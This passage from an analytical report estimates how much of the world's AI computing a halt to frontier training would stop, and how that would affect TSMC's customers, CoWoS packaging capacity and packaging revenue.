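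TSMC's annual report is more cautious. It warns that sales could vary significantly if growth in customers' products, "particularly in the AI sector, is volatile or not sustainable," and that losing a top customer could hurt its results. This is partly standard legal language, and the previous year's report contained nearly the same sentence, but the warning describes the risk Fontanelli had in mind.

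Wei did not name the new players, but most of the obvious candidates depend on frontier developers. OpenAI, which has been working with Broadcom on its own accelerator, would be a new name behind TSMC's orders, but it already accounts for a great deal of demand through Microsoft, Oracle and others. Anthropic's use of TPUs also adds to TSMC's business, but Anthropic is another frontier developer.

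AI clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which were among the first to receive Nvidia's Rubin systems, depend on demand from larger AI companies. CoreWeave's largest contracts in 2025 included OpenAI and Meta, and Nebius signed large deals with Microsoft and Meta. If those customers needed less computing, the AI clouds would have to find others, because they have no search engine or shopping site that could use the spare capacity. Some may also have borrowed heavily to buy their chips. In a halt, they could cut their orders faster than the hyperscalers.

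Tesla is a better example for Wei's case. Its AI5 and AI6 chips are mainly for cars and robots, so a halt to frontier training would barely reduce demand for them, though Tesla has split the work between TSMC and Samsung. Nvidia's industrial and enterprise customers may be similar, since many of them adapt existing models or only run them. But Nvidia reports their purchases together with those of the AI clouds, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 195% growth came from each group.

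Even the frontier developers buy computing for more than training. Chiam and colleagues attribute much of the shortage in early 2026 to customers using AI agents. They report that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February and could have added more with more computing power. A developer in that position would start using some of its training chips to serve customers the day after a halt. However, Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC's confidence in demand several years ahead comes from the major AI developers' commitments to buy computing, which the developers presumably made because they expected to train better models.

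Wei's reply is therefore convincing about the failure of a single cloud company, since others would probably take its chips. It is much less convincing about a halt to frontier training, because most of the new demand we can trace ultimately comes from the same developers.

The table ranks customers by how much of their business at TSMC probably depends on frontier training. The ranks are judgements because neither TSMC nor its customers publish orders by final use.

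| TSMC customer | Main chips | Node | Main final users | Exposure to a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell and Rubin GPUs | N5 family; N3 | Frontier developers, cloud tenants, recommendation systems, enterprises | High, and by far the largest in dollars |
| Broadcom, with Google | TPU v7 and v8 | N3 | Google, Anthropic, cloud tenants | High for TPUs; lower for switch chips |
| Amazon, with design partners | Trainium3 | N3 | Anthropic, cloud tenants | High, because one developer matters so much |
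| AMD | MI350 and MI400 accelerators; PC and server processors | N3; N2 | OpenAI, cloud companies, PC and server buyers | Medium |
| Marvell | Custom AI chips; networking chips | Varies | Cloud companies | Medium, with little public evidence |
| Meta, with design partners | MTIA | N3 | Recommendation systems | Low |
| MediaTek | Phone processors; some TPU work | Mostly N3 for its best phone chips | Phone buyers, Google | Low |
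| Apple | iPhone and Mac processors | N3; N2 | Phone and PC buyers | Very low |

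## How much AI computing goes to training frontier models

A broad halt would have stopped about 19% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and a narrow halt about 2% to 4%. A halt with chip limits would stop the same work as a broad halt, and its extra effect would be on new chips. These percentages describe the use of chips already running, so they are only a starting point for estimating how many new orders TSMC would lose.

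The estimate multiplies three numbers:

share stopped by a broad halt = frontier developers' share of AI computing × research share of their computing

share stopped by a narrow halt = the result above × final training runs' share of research compute

We can't tell from ownership figures how much AI computing goes to training frontier models, because the hyperscalers rent out many of their accelerators and use others for recommendation systems.

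### What the five largest developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each of five frontier developers had in December 2025. The estimates cover all capacity for research, training and inference, including chips that sat idle some of the time.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
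| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | – | 38% |

The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's data-centre capacity, which OpenAI disclosed was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 gigawatts a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity into a number of chips by assuming that what OpenAI added each year had the same mix of GPUs that Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. The mix matters because newer chips do more work with the same power. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so one gigawatt can run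 about 690,000 of them. A GPU in Nvidia's newer GB200 system draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of two and a half H100s, so one gigawatt of those is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

OpenAI's spending gives nearly the same estimate. It reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which at that year's rental prices implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents by December. The main uncertainty is what the 1.9 gigawatts covers. Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on it covering only computing equipment. If it also covers cooling and other overheads, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100-equivalents.

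Anthropic has not published a comparable power figure, so the estimate relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used about half of this power and that Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs used the rest. Trainium2 does less work per watt, but raising its share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

Evidence from particular sites supports a figure of this size. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere. The spending data fit less well, because Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, while the memo put its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have paid less per chip or added most of its capacity late in the year.

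The Google DeepMind estimate is much less certain because Google does not publish how much computing the lab gets. Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google probably owned and assumes that 69% were running. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing served its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of the cloud half, mainly through business customers' use of Gemini, and that DeepMind used 57% of the other half. DeepMind's total share would then be 46% of Google's running chips, but anything from a third to two-thirds is plausible.

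Meta poses the same problem. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and roughly three-quarters of them were running. Epoch AI assigns about half of the running capacity to the AI lab and the rest mainly to recommendation systems. Epoch AI also adds a small amount of rented capacity. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of the company's chips were in two data-centre campuses near Memphis, Tennessee, whose size we know from company statements and satellite images.

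If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the total is probably between 5.2 million and 7.5 million H100-equivalents, or 33% to 47% of the world's running capacity. The total would be far outside that range only if several of the estimates were wrong in the same direction, which would be unlikely.

The world total is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were still in warehouses or waiting for installation. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million were running, but if it took two, only 12 million were. The five developers' 6.13 million would be 51% of that lower total. But a longer delay would also mean fewer running chips at Google and Meta, which brings the five developers' share down to about 47%.

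In the main estimate, the other 62% of capacity went to many kinds of work. According to Epoch AI, the likely uses include language-model work by smaller developers, running open-weight models (which anyone can download), recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics. Most of this work would continue under any of the three halts, but some of the smaller developers' research would stop.

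### Research and inference inside a developer

OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and half for inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If all five developers split their computing this way, their research compute would total 3.06 million H100-equivalents, or 19% of the world total. All five belong to American companies, so an American pause could cover most of this research compute.

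The even split describes a single year, and the ratio was changing fast. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024, of which Epoch AI attributes $1.8 billion to inference, leaving nearly three-quarters for research. In 2025, research spending grew from about $5 billion to about $8 billion, but inference spending grew much faster, so research fell to half of the total.

Anthropic seems to have devoted a larger share of its computing spending to training. It spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI uses. Its revenue was $4.5 billion and its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) was 40%, so inference cost about $2.7 billion. Training therefore made up about 60% of the combined spending on training and inference. This calculation treats every direct cost of serving customers as computing, which probably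 overstates inference somewhat.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that it says mainly covers shared AI research. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that Google DeepMind had about 1 million H100-equivalents for research, or 63% of DeepMind's estimated computing. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training took 40% of all Google's computing, which would be nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or 86% of DeepMind's total. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Google's statement about its cloud business, because it would leave almost nothing for Google's other internal uses once DeepMind's consumer products are counted.

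Meta's lab and SpaceXAI have not published how much of their computing goes to research. Both probably used more than half for it, since neither had a paid AI business on the scale of OpenAI's. If we assume 50% to 70% for these two, 60% for Anthropic, and 1 million H100-equivalents for research at DeepMind, the five developers' research compute is 21% to 23% of the world total. OpenAI's ratio is therefore probably a little low for the group in 2025, but the error is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing the five had.

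Leaving out other developers biases the result in the same direction. Microsoft and Amazon also train large models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low enough to affect many developers behind the frontier. About 9.9 million H100-equivalents were running outside the five, and every 10% of that capacity used for frontier research would add six percentage points to the 19%.

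The smallest of these developers would add very little. Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese AI companies, spent $216 million and $141 million on research compute in the latest year for which they had published figures, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. The large companies whose compute use we don't know, above all Microsoft and Amazon, could change the result.

### Final training runs

A halt that covered only final training runs, which produce the finished models, would stop much less computing, because most research compute goes to other work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released.

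Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their research spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations each model took to train:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed that chips achieved 15% to 35% of their peak speed during pre-training, a fraction known as utilisation, and that computing was priced at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, since a company pays for the computing some months before it releases the model.

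The Sanders-Casar bill sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size would take about 11 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million. OpenAI's final runs cost about $500 million in total, so several of them could easily have exceeded the threshold. The final runs for a full year's models cost Z.ai about $27 million and MiniMax about $32 million. On the same assumptions, each of these two companies used little more than 10^25 operations across all its final runs, so most or all of their individual models were probably below the threshold.

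MiniMax's 22.6% therefore may not represent the developers that a narrow halt would affect. It also depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's ratio falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's.

| Computing, December 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, all uses | 6.13 million | 38% |
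| Research compute, at half of the above | 3.06 million | 19% |
| Final runs, at MiniMax's 22.6% of research | 0.69 million | 4.3% |
| Final runs, at Z.ai's 12.3% | 0.38 million | 2.4% |
| Final runs, at OpenAI's 9.6% | 0.29 million | 1.8% |

OpenAI's ratio is the most relevant because OpenAI works at the frontier, and it implies that a narrow halt would have an effect of about 2%. But a legal limit would also ban large runs that never lead to a product. Meta's biggest disclosed training run of 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, and Meta never released the model. Denain and Wu's method counts a run like that as exploration, so 4% is still a sensible upper figure even if MiniMax is a poor example.

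These ratios measure spending, while the first two steps measure computing capacity. Denain and Wu warn that experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them. Final runs would therefore account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Spending is still the more useful measure for TSMC, because an accelerator used for experiments has to be bought by someone and rented by the developer even for the time it sits idle.

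### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

All of these figures depend on telling training apart from inference. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model runs with fixed parameters while it attempts practice tasks, as it does in inference.

By a rough calculation, generating text can take up most of the chips' time when a developer trains a model on its own output. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, and training on that token takes about six. If the developer trains on everything the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. But chips are much less efficient at generating text, because they produce it one token at a time and spend much of the time fetching data from memory. If they reach 5% of peak speed while generating and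 30% while training, generation takes up two-thirds of their time. That share would be higher if the developer discarded the worse attempts without training on them.

Denain and Wu allow for this by assuming a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, well below their range for pre-training. The appendix to their analysis has an even lower range of 1% to 10%. Halving the assumed utilisation doubles the estimated cost of the same number of operations. As developers do more reinforcement learning, the cost of a final run becomes harder to work out from its operation count.

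This also weakens a narrow halt that sets its limit in operations. Ten thousand H100s running at 5% of peak speed need nearly eight months to reach 10^25 operations, compared with about a month at 40%. A developer could run reinforcement learning on a cluster that size for almost that long and stay under the threshold, so a narrow halt could stop an even smaller share of computing than final runs use now.

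The 50% research share comes from company budgets, which divide computing by purpose, so attempts generated for reinforcement learning count as research. To an inspector who only watched the chips, generating those attempts would look very similar to inference. If regulators let everything that looked like inference continue, a broad halt would stop less than 19% of computing. If they were strict, the halt might also stop some ordinary uses, such as a developer's own engineers using its model to write code.

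### How the shares changed in 2026

The five developers' share of AI computing probably rose in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing, three times as much as in 2025, and outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. Epoch AI concluded in May that this growth would roughly quadruple the two companies' computing capacity again, while the world's capacity grew about threefold. If the other three developers' capacity grew at the same rate as the world's, the five would finish 2026 with about 44% of the total.

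Some of this growth is only chips moving from one frontier developer to another. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of SpaceXAI's other Memphis site for $1.25 billion a month. That raises Anthropic's share and lowers SpaceXAI's without changing the total for the five.

The split between research and inference in 2026 is much less clear. Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering has the best recent data on spending. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, reports that compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew much faster, from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion. The $18.8 billion covers both research and inference, so it doesn't show the split. Faster revenue growth would normally suggest a shift towards inference, but a company can also serve each customer more cheaply over time.

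In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and earned $11.6 billion, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports. At the 40% gross margin of 2025, serving customers would have cost $6.9 billion, more than the company's whole computing bill, so the margin must have risen. How far it rose makes an enormous difference:

| Assumed gross margin | Cost of serving customers | Share of computing left for research |
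|---|---|---|
| 60% | $4.6bn | 17% |
| 75% | $2.9bn | 48% |
| 85% | $1.7bn | 69% |

Palazzolo puts Anthropic's margin at 85% in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If this is the gross margin on all revenue, research took more than two-thirds of Anthropic's computing despite the company's huge growth in sales. The research share would be lower if the margin left out some of the cost of serving users, such as the cost of free accounts.

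Other evidence suggests a shift towards inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity, though the difference may partly reflect more efficient software. With the five developers at 44% of the world total, a broad halt would affect 18% of computing if research used 40% of their capacity, 22% if it used half, and 26% if it used 60%. The 22% figure is slightly above the one for 2025. The figures for final runs cover only 2024 and 2025. If final runs still make up the same share of research computing, a narrow halt would still affect 2% to 5% of all computing.

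Anthropic's filing does not disclose how much the company pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually, according to Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the filing how much of Anthropic's research spending goes to Trainium chips, TPUs or Nvidia GPUs.

### Why some market estimates are higher

Market researchers sometimes give training a much larger share. The Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) puts training at 41.4% of spending in 2025, or $16.3 billion, and inference at 58.6%, or $23.1 billion. Using 41% instead of 19% would more than double the estimated effect on TSMC of a broad halt.

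But these figures cover only spending on AI platforms, a $39.4 billion market that includes services for training and running models, rather than all use of the world's accelerators. OpenAI and Anthropic alone spent about $23 billion on computing in 2025, and Google and Meta used millions of H100-equivalents of their own. Futurum's training category also includes models that a halt to frontier training would not affect, such as a fraud detector that a bank pays a cloud company to train.

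The two estimates can both be right. If training took 41% of all AI computing at the end of 2025, it used about 6.6 million H100-equivalents, and the five developers' research would account for a little under half of that. The rest would have gone to recommendation systems, smaller models and other work, most of which could continue during a halt.

The Futurum Group's figures are more useful for showing the trend. Training's share of this spending fell from 73.9% in 2022 to about half in 2024, and the firm expects it to be 28.3% in 2030. It still expects spending on training to more than double between 2025 and 2030, to $42.2 billion.

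## CoWoS packaging: what it does and what its capacity was built for

A broad halt would idle about 26,000 wafers a month of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, a fifth of the total, if packaging orders fell in proportion to the computing that the halt stopped. Customers already waiting for capacity would probably take up some of this, leaving about 15,000 wafers a month idle. TSMC's wafer lines are easier to fill, because a factory that makes N3 accelerators can make N3 phone processors instead. Phones don't use CoWoS, so most replacement orders for the packaging lines would have to come from other data-centre chips.

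### From interposer to finished package

An accelerator has to read its memory at several terabytes a second. High-bandwidth memory reaches that speed by using many connections at once. Each stack on an H100 has 1,024 data connections, and the newest generation of stacks has twice as many. An ordinary circuit board has no room for so many wires between two chips. CoWoS puts an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, underneath the processor and the memory to connect them.

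The process has five main steps:

1. TSMC makes interposers on a 300 mm wafer, with older equipment than a modern processor needs. If the interposer is silicon, TSMC also etches holes through it and fills them with copper, so that power and signals can reach the underside.
2. Testers check the processor dies before packaging, a step called chip probe, because one bad die can ruin a whole package.
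3. Machines place the good dies and the memory stacks on the interposer wafer and join them to it through thousands of tiny solder bumps. This is the "chip-on-wafer" part of the name. Resin then fills the gaps and holds everything in place.
4. TSMC thins the wafer from behind, adds larger bumps and saws it into separate modules.
5. Machines mount each module on a substrate, a small multilayer board that spreads the connections far enough apart for an ordinary circuit board. This is the "on-substrate" part. The finished package then goes through a final test.

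Epoch AI estimates that a chip spends about eight weeks in packaging, final assembly and testing. A failed package is expensive because the processor and memory in it are usually lost too. The four largest accelerator designers spent $31.5 billion on high-bandwidth memory in 2025, nearly four times what they spent on CoWoS.

Analysts measure CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers. A "CoWoS wafer" is therefore separate from the N3 or N5 wafer the processor is cut from, and each accelerator uses part of both.

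### The S, L and R variants

The variants differ in their interposers. CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon, which allows the finest wiring but is hard to make very large. CoWoS-R uses layers of copper and polymer, which are cheaper and more flexible but can't hold such dense wiring. CoWoS-L is also mostly copper and polymer, but has small silicon bridges where chips need dense connections, so it can be made larger than CoWoS-S and still link its chips at high speed.

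In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's H100-generation GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's accelerators all use CoWoS-S. Nvidia's Blackwell, which joins two large dies, uses CoWoS-L. Too many early CoWoS-L packages failed, but a design change had mostly fixed the problem by late 2024. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research firm, expected CoWoS-L's share to reach 75% by the end of 2026. TrendForce, another Taiwanese research firm, expects it to remain the main method for AI chips through 2028, according to a September headline on I-Connect007.

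This shift raises TSMC's revenue per packaging wafer, since Epoch AI prices a CoWoS-S wafer at $12,000 and a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000. TSMC may also charge more for the same work. 许's *台积电拟上调先进封装价格10%-20%，英伟达、AMD成本承压* cites supply-chain sources who say TSMC is considering an increase of 10% to 20%. TSMC had not confirmed this by late October, when Tom's Hardware published *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

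### Why larger packages use more capacity

A chipmaking machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, in one exposure, which engineers call one reticle. The H100's die nearly fills it, so designers who want more computing in one package have to combine several dies and add more memory stacks to supply them with data. The interposer has to grow to hold them all.

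TSMC already makes 5.5-reticle packages, and 98% of them work, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. It plans a 14-reticle version with 20 memory stacks for 2028 and a larger one with 24 stacks for 2029. According to 张, C.C. Wei said in October that TSMC was also developing a nine-reticle version.

In a simple layout, the number of packages per wafer falls quickly. The last column assumes square interposers and an unusable 3-millimetre edge around the wafer.

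| Interposer size | Area | Wafer area ÷ interposer area | Interposers that fit on a wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 2,831 mm² | 25 | 17 |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,719 mm² | 15 | 10 |
| 9 reticles | 7,722 mm² | 9 | 5 |
| 14 reticles | 12,012 mm² | 6 | 3 |

A 14-reticle interposer is about four times as large as a 3.3-reticle one, but it uses nearly six times as much of a wafer because large squares fit badly on a disc. TSMC is developing a method called CoPoS that replaces the wafer with a rectangular panel. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the target for pilot production, with full production in 2028 or 2029.

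HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026), a Hungarian report on the possible price rise, attributes part of the shortage to larger packages with more memory, which reduce hourly output and take longer to test.

Because packages are getting larger, the number of accelerators is a poor guide to packaging demand. If developers bought the same number of chips in 2028 as in 2026, they could need far more CoWoS wafers. A larger package also does more work, so a given amount of computing does not necessarily need more packaging than it used to.

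### Monthly capacity since 2023

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so outsiders estimate it from what TSMC's suppliers, customers and investors tell them. The figures below for 2023 to 2025 are year-end benchmarks that Epoch AI took from TrendForce and SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site. The 2026 range comes from institutional investors whom the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News quoted in June, according to TrendForce. The 2027 figure comes from *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), which calls it market chatter.

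| Year | Estimated wafers per month | Growth in the year, from midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2027 | 200,000 or more | 1.5-fold |

In May, TSMC forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or at least 19-fold in total. If capacity reaches 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, that growth rate implies it was below about 10,600 in 2022, which is roughly consistent with the estimate of 13,000 to 16,000 for 2023.

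Forecasts of CoWoS capacity for 2026 rose repeatedly. In June 2025 DIGITIMES expected only 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, because it thought growth in Nvidia's shipments would slow. In March 2026 the research firm IDC put TSMC's target at 125,000 in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026). In July equipment makers said TSMC had first planned 110,000 and would end the year above 130,000, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). They considered 200,000 a low target for 2027, and some in the market hoped for 240,000 to 260,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 260,000 as the plan for 2028.

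A figure of 130,000 would also raise the revenue calculation's estimate of growth in average CoWoS capacity between 2025 and 2026 to about 86%, from the 60% implied by Epoch AI's older benchmark. The higher estimate makes it more plausible that TSMC's accelerator revenue doubled in 2026.

TSMC can't immediately expand its capacity or stop expanding it. Chen reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and HardverFokusz.hu reports that a new plant takes three years to reach full output. If a halt to frontier AI training began tomorrow, new machines would keep arriving for months unless TSMC cancelled the orders.

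### Which customers use the capacity

Nvidia has used more than half of the world's CoWoS capacity since at least 2024. The 2024 and 2025 estimates below come from Epoch AI, which works out packaging demand from chip sales and inventories. The 2024 shares for AMD and Google are calculated from Epoch's wafer counts.

The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 probably come from Morgan Stanley. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, credits the bank with forecasting the shift from Nvidia to AMD. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* gives detailed figures for the same shift but doesn't name the research firm behind them.

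| Share of CoWoS wafers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 53.4% | 58.5% | 53.4% | 45.6% |
| AMD | 14% | 8.6% | 9% | 20% |
| Google | 15% | 13% | – | – |

The two halves of the table are not fully comparable because Epoch AI divides by estimated supply, while the forecasts divide by total demand, which may include orders that nobody can fill. Other analysts' estimates for the earlier years are usually close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use at 192,000 wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. JP Morgan's 2025 figure for Google's TPUs was higher than Epoch AI's, 96,000 against 81,000, but it counted all of Broadcom's orders, which could include chips for other companies.

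Nvidia's orders are expected to grow even as its share falls. Digital Citizen reports that Nvidia's demand will grow by 57% in 2027, to 1.2 million wafers, while total demand nearly doubles to 2.7 million. AMD's demand would roughly quadruple, from 130,000 wafers to 530,000. More than half of that increase would be for Venice, AMD's new server processor, rather than accelerators.

The four largest accelerator designers, including Amazon, took about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. A separate estimate by Epoch AI, with a different allowance for production time and inventory, puts their share above 90%. The same four companies used only about a tenth of the newest logic wafers. Cuts by them would therefore leave a much larger share of packaging capacity unused than of wafer capacity.

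### How much TSMC earns from packaging

TSMC publishes the share of its revenue that comes from all advanced packaging, a wider category than CoWoS. In January 2026 its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the share had been about 8% in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, and would be in the low teens in 2026 (TSMC's call for the fourth quarter of 2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
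| Advanced packaging's share of revenue | about 8% | slightly over 10% | low teens (forecast) |
| TSMC's total revenue | $90bn | $122bn | $176bn |
| Implied packaging revenue | $7bn | just over $12bn | $19–23bn |
| Four designers' CoWoS spending (Epoch AI) | $4.0bn | $8.3bn | – |

The 2026 range is based on reading "low teens" as 11% to 13%. If packaging revenue reached the top of the 2026 range, it would have more than tripled in two years.

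About a third of packaging revenue in 2025, or $4 billion, did not come from the four designers' CoWoS orders. Other companies used up to 13% of CoWoS capacity, which would explain roughly $1 billion of the difference. Much of the rest probably came from packaging phone processors and from stacking dies on top of one another. Epoch AI's wafer prices could also be too low, which would make the difference look larger than it is. We shouldn't treat all of TSMC's packaging revenue as AI revenue, though the AI share seems to be growing.

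### Was the capacity built for training?

CoWoS capacity began to grow rapidly just as AI developers started building enormous clusters of H100s. It is partly true that the lines TSMC had in 2023 and 2024 were built for training, but this isn't true of the capacity it has now. If it were, a halt would hit packaging much harder than training's share of computing suggests.

The early expansion of CoWoS capacity did coincide with a training boom. Research still took most of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024, and xAI opened its Memphis site that year with about 100,000 H100s, mainly to train its Grok models. CoWoS was the main bottleneck at the time. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025.

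Even a very large training cluster needs few packaging wafers. If one wafer holds 25 H100 packages, 100,000 H100s need 4,000 wafers, about eight days of TSMC's CoWoS output at the end of 2023. Nvidia used about 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, enough for dozens of such clusters. Most of its chips went to many smaller installations with mixed uses. Nvidia estimated in February 2024 that inference had brought in about 40% of its data-centre revenue over the previous year.

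CoWoS is older than the AI boom. TSMC began producing these packages in 2012 for programmable chips from Xilinx.

Timing is a stronger argument against the idea that CoWoS capacity was built for training. More than 70% of the capacity TSMC is expected to have at the end of 2026 did not exist at the end of 2024, and by 2025 inference had caught up with research at OpenAI. TSMC's planning also depended on what people did with finished models. Wei told investors in January that he was "very nervous" about spending $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, so he had asked the cloud companies whether demand was real. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. One said AI had improved its social media software and brought in more users.

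Wei's account suggests that TSMC wanted proof of paying users before it built more CoWoS lines. However, he had an interest in reassuring investors, and TSMC has never published a split of CoWoS orders between training and inference.

CoWoS packages also suit inference because memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate text. The connection between processor and memory is therefore at least as valuable for serving users as for training. The packaging itself would not stop a buyer from using the chips for inference after a halt.

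Training still affects the newest capacity because TSMC builds it to meet expected demand. TSMC now works with customers at least two to three years ahead, so the lines due in 2027 reflect forecasts made when customers expected better models to keep arriving. A long halt would remove one reason for those forecasts, even if most of the chips would never have trained a frontier model.

### Other work for the CoWoS lines

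Most phone processors use simpler packaging without an interposer or high-bandwidth memory. Apple's A20 is a partial exception. It uses wafer-level multi-chip module (WMCM) packaging, which DIGITIMES expects to add to demand for chip-on-wafer capacity. TSMC might therefore be able to use some of the same machines for CoWoS and WMCM, but Apple will not order more phone chips just because those machines are idle.

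Server processors are a much better prospect. According to Digital Citizen, AMD's Venice will need about 270,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, or 22,500 a month, up from 50,000 in all of 2026. These figures imply 25 processors per wafer in both years. Most of the growth comes from AI agents, which could keep running under a broad halt, so most of this demand should survive.

Some high-end network switches also use CoWoS. Designers are starting to put optical connections in the same package as the switch chip, which uses less power than sending electrical signals to a separate module. Wei said in July that TSMC had begun production of its own optical platform, COUPE, and expected it to become "fairly important" in the next few years. Nobody has published an estimate of how many CoWoS wafers switches use. Switch sales also depend on new data centres, so they would do little to offset lost demand if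 a halt slowed construction.

TSMC could also take back work from other companies. TrendForce reports that outside packagers were adding 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2026, which would bring the industry's total close to 200,000. At first sight, that is more than enough to replace the work a broad halt would remove.

However, much of this work would not use the machines that would be idle. Zeng reports that ASE, the largest outside packager, owed its recent growth mainly to chip probe and the on-substrate step. If TSMC took back the on-substrate work, its chip-on-wafer machines would still be idle. Only packages that an outside company makes from start to finish would use the whole line, and IDC expected that business to grow later.

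DIGITIMES forecast that methods similar to CoWoS would account for 28% of a worldwide capacity of 1.313 million wafers in 2026, or about 31,000 a month, which indicates how large the complete-package business could be. TSMC couldn't win all of that work, because it includes Chinese packaging for Huawei. It could more plausibly win back the Nvidia orders that went to Amkor, an American packager. Existing contracts would slow that shift, and the outside packagers would cut their prices to keep the work.

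TSMC has started buying silicon interposers from other companies. In October it placed a $2 billion order with the American foundry GlobalFoundries, according to a headline on Wallstreetcn, the Chinese financial site that published 许's report. TSMC could make more interposers itself if its own equipment were freed up, but it would probably still have to honour the order.

Intel's alternative, EMIB, puts small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of using a large interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges. Analysts asked about it twice on TSMC's July call, and Wei said he welcomed it. He said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", and that every chip Intel packaged could still be made from a TSMC wafer.

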